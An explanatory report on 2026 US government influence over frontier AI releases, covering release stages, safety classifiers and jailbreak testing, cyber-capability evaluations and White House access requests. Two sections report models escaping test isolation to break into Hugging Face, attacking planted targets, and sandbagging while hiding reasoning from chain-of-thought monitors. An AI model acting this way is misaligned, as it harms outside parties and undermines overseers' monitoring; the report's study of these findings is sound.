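# Government control over the release of frontier AI models, and when developers should go along with it

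## What does it mean for a government to control the release of an AI model?

Release control is any government influence over whether, when or to whom a developer makes an AI model available. It ranges from a request for early access to an order to shut a model down. It matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

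Normally the company that built a model decides whether it is safe to release. Officials sometimes disagree, wanting either more caution than the company or less. In 2026 the US government wanted more, and forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the company had judged them fit for their intended users. In an earlier dispute over military use, officials wanted less caution, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to give it unconditional access to the company's Claude models (Urwin, 2026, *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

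### The stages of release

People talk about releasing a model as if it happened on one day. In practice developers let a model out by degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, running from fully closed to fully open, and Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), called the choice between open and closed "a false dichotomy". For the disputes of 2026, five stages are enough:

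1. Internal use: the developer's own employees work with the model.
2. Trusted partners: selected outside organisations use it before the public does, or instead of the public.
3. Paid access over the internet: customers connect their own software to the model through an API, a channel for sending requests to the developer's servers.
4. General access: anyone can open an app such as ChatGPT and use the model.
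5. Published weights: the developer posts the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, and anyone can download and run them.

A model need not pass through all five stages. Anthropic initially gave Mythos, its first model to alarm officials, only to trusted partners. A developer can also put one model at two stages at once. When OpenAI prepared its Astra model for wide release in September 2026, it reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, to follow.

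Through the first four stages, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users only send it requests. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and revoke access. The developer can revoke access for particular users. In September 2026, for example, McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had cut off several accounts whose activity could have supported bioweapons development. The developer can also revoke access for everyone at once, because it can update or shut down every hosted copy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this as a reason to start with a few users and widen access slowly.

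Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been published and thousands of people have copied them. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and can run it without the developer's monitoring. The usual advice is therefore to leave releasing the weights until last. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing papers and high-level architecture first, then hosted access, then weights. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect as publishing them, except that the thief might keep them private.

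Withdrawing even a hosted model doesn't fully reverse the effects of its release. Users still know about any software flaws it has found for them, and withdrawal doesn't undo any copying. Urwin notes that US companies accuse Chinese rivals of training models on the output of American ones.

Internal use carries risks too, which a government will miss if it looks only at release. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees can use a research model and another before it reaches outsiders, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company also has a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of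 an instruction to stop.

### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers use several together because they assume each will sometimes fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers: training the model to refuse, automated checks on traffic, and later detection and disruption of abusive users. On OpenAI's own set of adversarial cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves roughly one request in twelve for the other layers to catch. A developer and a government that study the same model may agree that it can write a working attack but disagree about whether its safeguards would prevent a stranger from getting it to do so.

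The automated checks are mostly classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two. One read the model's answer as it appeared, and the other read the user's request and also checked it for attempts to fool the first. Researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what is harmful and what is allowed, so they could update the system by changing the text and generating new data. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a weakness in judging answers in isolation, and replaced that step with a classifier that reads each answer in the context of the whole conversation. To save computing power, they added a lightweight classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious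 ones to a more computationally intensive classifier. The final system used a fortieth as much computing power as their baseline conversation-reading classifier, and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. Perez and Sharma had testers attack their system for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. That result doesn't rule out narrower attacks, such as one that works on five of the eight. Developers also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, through bug bounties, and increasingly automate the search. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company had an automated system that found jailbreaks in its biological weapons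 safeguards at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Safeguards are harder to apply in cybersecurity, because a request to find a flaw in code looks the same whether it comes from the code's maintainer or a thief. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

### How developers make their own judgement

Most frontier developers have written down how they make release decisions. These documents, usually called safety frameworks, typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections or restrictions. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025. Their contents vary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve frameworks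 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, figures that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reproduces.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, defines two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal group of leaders recommends what to do, and the company's management decides.

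Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached the upper threshold, Critical. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and build working exploits for zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI decided on August 7, 2026 that Astra might qualify. On September 1 it announced that Astra did qualify, that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that the safeguards were now good enough to go ahead. OpenAI wrote the threshold and made both judgements under it.

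That is the obvious weakness of these frameworks as a substitute for public oversight. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguards sections do not specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The comparison in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points to a related problem. Outsiders often cannot audit thresholds or compare them across companies, so two developers can claim similar commitments while releasing at quite different speeds. Still, the Astra episode counts in the frameworks' favor, because the framework led a company to announce an alarming result about its own product and to slow down, at real commercial cost, though no law required it to.

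Competition limits how cautious any company will be on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The third version, published in February 2026, separated the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must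 argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic thereby concedes that its own judgement should not be final, but this leaves open whether a particular government's judgement should replace it.

### What officials can do about a release

The mildest form of release control is a request for early access. Officials, or a testing centre that works for them, try the model before its public release and tell the developer what they found. This does not delay the release by itself, but it gives the government its own evidence, so it does not have to guess or take the company's word.

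Officials may also ask a developer to change a release, by delaying it some weeks or limiting the model to a list of customers they have seen. The developer can legally refuse, but refusing may hurt the developer, since the same government buys software, grants export licences and can criticise it publicly. A "voluntary" delay can therefore be anything from an agreement based on shared concern to a demand backed by an unspoken threat, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which.

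A licence requirement goes further than a request because the developer may not release the model without permission. A general licensing system for AI would resemble the way regulators approve medicines, but the United States does not have one. Export law is narrower and lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company shares certain technology with foreigners. This can severely restrict a company whose customers and staff come from many countries.

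In the most extreme case, a government can order a developer to withdraw a model that people are already using. Such an order works only while the developer still hosts the model. If the weights have been published, the order could stop the company from distributing more copies but would do little about the ones already out. A government that fears open release therefore has to act beforehand, based on tests and forecasts instead of observed harm. With a hosted model, it can wait to see whether harm occurs, at least if the harm would stop when access does.

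### US policy from 2023 to 2025

American policy began with voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed at the White House to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that the companies had not agreed on a common set of tests. Fist (2023) of the Center for a New American Security pointed out that the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best available at the time.

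President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Neither the order nor the agreements gave the government the power to block a release.

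President Trump revoked the Biden order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and three days later signed one promoting US leadership in AI, according to a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM. The testing body continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the administration's plan of July 2025 still included evaluating models on national security grounds, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). But the administration's approach was generally hands-off. It backed a ban on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a larger bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

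The 2025 policy ended the duty to report, which had guaranteed officials a flow of information, but it did not remove a veto over releases, because officials had never had one. They also lost two years in which somebody might have written a statute. Meanwhile, OpenAI's score on one hacking exercise rose from 27% for its August 2025 model to 76% for its November one, as reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and Anthropic's Mythos followed in 2026. Officials who now wanted a say over releases had a testing centre that depended on companies' consent and laws that Congress had written for other purposes. In May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (2026) why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make vetting before release compulsory. The executive order that Trump signed on June 2 made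 such vetting voluntary.

The accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some of the companies asked for more than that. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before deployment. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a federal law requiring risk assessment, testing and audits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

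## Which model capabilities alarmed officials, and what do the tests show?

In 2026, officials worried mainly about hacking. It involves finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an outsider could abuse) and writing exploits (programs that abuse them). Defenders need to find flaws as much as attackers do, because they can't fix a flaw they don't know about. A working exploit is mostly useful for breaking in, although defenders sometimes write one to prove that a flaw is serious.

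People arguing about these models often conflate three claims: that a model can break into systems in a test, that it gives its users marginal uplift, and that someone has come to harm. Marginal uplift is how much a model adds to what a user could already do with other available tools. A model can pass a very hard test and still add little if attackers have another equally good tool. It can also add a lot for months before anyone uses it to cause harm. Most of the public evidence from 2026 concerns what models can do in tests.

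### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company wrote that in a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser and in other important software. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to the summary *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026).

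More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published its results, so the company withheld the details. This is uncomfortable for governments because anyone else with a comparable model could look for the same flaws and exploit them before the maintainers fixed them. New Zealand's cyber agency made roughly this point in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, warning that attackers would exploit newly found flaws faster and at greater scale than before.

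Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. This was a main reason why Anthropic limited the model to trusted partners through Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. On ten fully patched programs, Mythos Preview took control of what the program did next, which Anthropic graded as tier 5. Earlier models had managed only single crashes at tier 3.

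The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own evaluation of Mythos Preview, partly using capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. A later comparison put the success rate at a similar 68.6%, according to gentic.news.

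Each of these exercises tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network for practising attacks. Getting from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

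The test conditions were easy. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to a network with no active defenders or defensive software. The model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but that its performance against well-defended ones was still unknown. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have done better.

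The model failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the machinery, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An official relying on the April results would have been judging an outdated version.

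When President Trump signed his executive order on June 2, the best public evidence showed that one model could sometimes take over weak networks and could write exploits for strong software much more often than its predecessors. That same month, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months, not years, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

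### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model of the summer, at the High level of its Preparedness Framework. In August, days after announcing that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with fewer restrictions, to help them prepare for autonomous attacks. Many defenders had complained that frontier models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

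The Critical threshold requires zero-day exploits against many hardened systems, or a new kind of attack on hardened targets. A hardened system is one deliberately configured to resist attack. The distinction matters because most of AISI's evidence about Mythos Preview came from unhardened networks.

OpenAI's first evidence for putting Astra at this level was a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI distrusted the score because Astra might have seen material about those flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score better indicates how Astra handles unfamiliar flaws, and it is still high for problems of this kind. OpenAI reported that, while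 working on these problems, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

Human experts then directed Astra in attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a complete attack on the browser that broke out of the sandbox (the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI based its Critical designation on these results and the benchmarks.

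An outside security company, Irregular, tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber suite gives a model current, off-the-shelf software and hardware and a goal such as running code on the target. Nobody has planted a flaw, so the model may have to find a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a total of 86 challenges solved out of 226, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

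| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did about equally well at every level below elite. Human intuition about difficulty evidently isn't a very good guide to how well these models will do on a task, which is a problem for anyone who wants to set a legal threshold by listing tasks.

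Astra found new flaws in a widely used database, a browser and an up-to-date phone. The browser exploit would not have been enough to take over a normally configured machine, because Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. The phone flaw only let an app that could already read text messages change or delete them. In a separate set of longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, against Sol's 27%. Evasion tasks were the only ones on which Astra made no real progress, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%.

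Irregular judged that attackers could do meaningful damage with Astra, but that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That finding is hard to reconcile with the designation, which depends on performance against hardened targets. OpenAI's experts did see Astra defeat two such targets, but the threshold refers to "many". On the evidence available in September, Astra looks like a borderline case that OpenAI treated as meeting the threshold. That was sensible, since the designation triggered stronger safeguards and did not stop the launch. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations on September 3, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026), and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days.

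### The UK's hardest test

AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it included much of what the spring tests had lacked. AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The network's corporate, management and research sections have separate systems for managing accounts. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines monitors for malicious activity. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted way in.

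Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login for it. Its goal was to take administrative control of the research section and prove it had done so by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. AISI gave the model no further guidance.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The price of compromising this network therefore fell by about 60% between two models released less than three months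 apart. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the part of the Critical threshold about new attacks on hardened targets better than anything OpenAI had published in September.

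The conditions still matter a good deal, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them in detail:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The result therefore measures what the models can do, and not what a stranger could get the public version to do.
- No human or AI defender was watching. A security team might have noticed an intruder during a run of 15 hours, though perhaps not during one of five.
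- A setup error gave the models a better start than AISI intended. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected machines without first breaking into the ones that faced the outside world.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

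The setup error is the most important of these for judging whether a model could attack a company from the internet. The models skipped part of the break-in, so the result is mainly evidence about how an intruder moves from a foothold to full control. OpenAI's and Irregular's tests do show Astra finding flaws in the kind of software that faces the internet, but no published test combined both stages against a defended network.

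Other features of the test could make it harder than attacking a real company. Zero Energy is small, new and tidy, while most companies have forgotten accounts and old machines that give an attacker extra openings, although they also tend to use cloud services that Zero Energy leaves out. A human steering the model, or a larger budget, could also improve the results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to put fewer systems on the open internet and to install patches within hours.

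AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its launch, but published its results on December 1, when GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for three months. The strongest public evidence of dangerous capability in 2026 became public after most of the year's release decisions.

### When a model under test reaches real systems

A test can itself do damage. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in writing exploits, although nobody had asked them to attack another company. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems, and held back one large training run until August 28. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

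The incident did not involve Astra, but it shaped how OpenAI tested the model. The company took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

That result is encouraging, but another of OpenAI's findings makes it less so. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model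 to evade monitoring. Still, evaluations like the ones in this section depend on the model performing as well as it can, and that is getting harder to check.

### How much do the models add?

The direct way to measure marginal uplift is to give one group of people the model and another the best tools they could otherwise get, then compare their results on the same task. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, and the tests by OpenAI and Irregular compared models only with each other.

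The Firefox result, 181 exploits against two, suggests that in April someone with Mythos Preview could do far more than someone with Opus 4.6. But how much a model adds to what someone can do depends on the best alternative available. By mid-May AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on the expert exercises and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news. That put it about level with the April version of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview therefore added much less for someone who could also use GPT-5.5, even though its own test performance hadn't changed. AISI attributed the new hacking abilities to general improvements in AI. If that is right, any company that builds a strong enough general model should expect it to be good at hacking too.

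Uplift also depends on who is using the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* describes people without security training asking Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities and leaving it to search overnight. For them, the model replaces years of learning. A government hacking unit already has the skill and gains mostly from greater speed and lower costs. At $168 a run, it could try many more targets than its staff could handle. Officials could therefore draw quite different conclusions about a release from the same test results, depending on whether they are worried about teenagers or foreign intelligence services.

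### Attacks outside the laboratory

In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Software makers were already finding and fixing far more flaws than before. The project that maintains Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched over a thousand flaws in a month. But Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

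Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This probably doesn't contradict its earlier statement, because the flood of patches was for newly discovered flaws, while the attacks it was seeing used old ones. The agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

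The attackers were using agentic frameworks, software that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security professionals built these frameworks for authorised testing. The most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The NCSC says the frameworks give attackers no new hacking tools, but an AI agent works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns at once from its failures and costs little to run. For now it is also noisy and so easy to detect, which fits Astra's lack of progress on evasion. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold to use later.

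American agencies reported much the same. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice dated December 5, describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. A Trump executive order told agencies to use the term.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Skinner also notes that US agencies and companies had a wave of technology outages in the preceding weeks, but that officials attributed most of them to technical faults, so the outages should not be counted as AI attacks.

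ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. The size of the problem is therefore hard to judge. Artex gives a rough idea of how such tools spread. Its developers released it in July as open-source software, which anyone can copy, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on October 8. A search covering June 1 to November 24 found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

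AI has contributed to actual harm, but the warnings do not establish that Mythos Preview or Astra did. The NCSC blamed the combination of hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Officials cannot switch off open models, because the weights are already public. The resellers, however, sell unauthorised access to models that a developer hosts, possibly including frontier ones. If investigators found that many attackers used resellers, that would strengthen the case that developers' access controls are too weak.

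Officials' requests appear to have had little to do with biological weapons, the other danger developers most often test for. The June 2 executive order defines the models it covers by their cyber capabilities, and Astra's Critical rating was for cybersecurity. Anthropic did cut off accounts in September over possible bioweapons work, but it did so as part of policing its own users.

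## What have officials asked companies to hold back without a legal order?

Between April and September 2026, the White House asked AI companies at least three times, without a legal order, to withhold a model from people who would otherwise have had access. In April it objected when Anthropic wanted to let more organisations use Mythos Preview. In June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved companies before the public. In September it asked both companies not to share new models with Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them. The companies mostly complied, and each restriction ended within weeks. Much of the detail comes from unnamed officials and insiders who spoke to reporters, because the government explained very little in public.

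### Wider access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April with about 50 partners. By the end of the month it wanted to add about 70 more, for a total of around 120. On April 29 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan, and an administration official told Bloomberg the same. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials objected that Mythos might be misused and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model.

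On the day Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos, a small group in a private online forum got into the model without permission. Anthropic was still investigating when the White House objected, according to AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*. Each new partner brings more employees and accounts that somebody could steal or misuse, so officials had some reason to worry about misuse and go slowly. But the intruders got in when Anthropic had only just begun sharing the model, so keeping the number of partners at 50 would not have fixed whatever let them in.

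The argument about computing power is different because it doesn't concern danger to the public. On this point the White House was acting like a large customer protecting its own access. Large models run on scarce chips, and when demand exceeds supply the developer has to slow its service or ration it. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described agencies across the government as "clamoring" for access, although Trump had told them in February to stop using Anthropic's technology and the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

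Anthropic disputed the claim. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more organisations. The press accounts contain no figures from either side. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was considering a new fundraising round, partly to pay for enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. That suggests capacity was a concern for the company's longer-term growth, but it doesn't show whether 70 more organisations would have strained it in May.

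The expansion went ahead, at about twice the size of the one officials had opposed. On June 2, nearly five weeks after the objection became public, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 organisations in total had access that month. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the decision followed several weeks of work with the US government, existing partners, the security industry and maintainers of open-source software. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

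Anthropic did not say why officials changed their minds, or whether the original 70 organisations were all in the new group. Officials may have won tighter security conditions, Anthropic may have found more computing power, or the White House may simply have given way. Whatever the reason, the wait delayed wider use of Mythos Preview, which the first partners had already used to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Many of the newcomers ran power, water, healthcare and communications systems. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

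### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages. It did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

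Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. The executive order of June 2 had promised a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before release. Officials had not yet built that process, so they asked OpenAI to hold back while they did.

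Altman told staff about the plan on Wednesday, June 24. The same day, he discussed the model with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted assurance that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. On Thursday Altman sent employees a memo, which The Information obtained. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. He added that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". The limited preview began on Friday, June 26.

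OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, objected more bluntly to the policy, saying that this sort of government access process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said only that the 20 companies' participation "has been shared with the government", which makes it sound as if OpenAI had merely informed officials, whereas Altman's memo describes approval. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, executives say that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but that they could not give details of how officials chose. An excluded company would therefore have had no criteria to meet and no obvious person to complain to.

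OpenAI's own results partly support the officials' view that GPT-5.6 was as capable as Mythos. On ExploitBench, Sol (the most powerful version of GPT-5.6) was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell short of the Critical threshold. AISI's later finding that Sol failed every attempt on the Zero Energy range fits that conclusion.

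So the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough for the public to use a model of that strength. The test scores were not really in dispute, since a model can match Mythos Preview on a benchmark and still be below Critical. OpenAI had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100s, a common type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. If officials had found a weakness that this search missed, they would have had a strong argument for delay, but they published no such finding.

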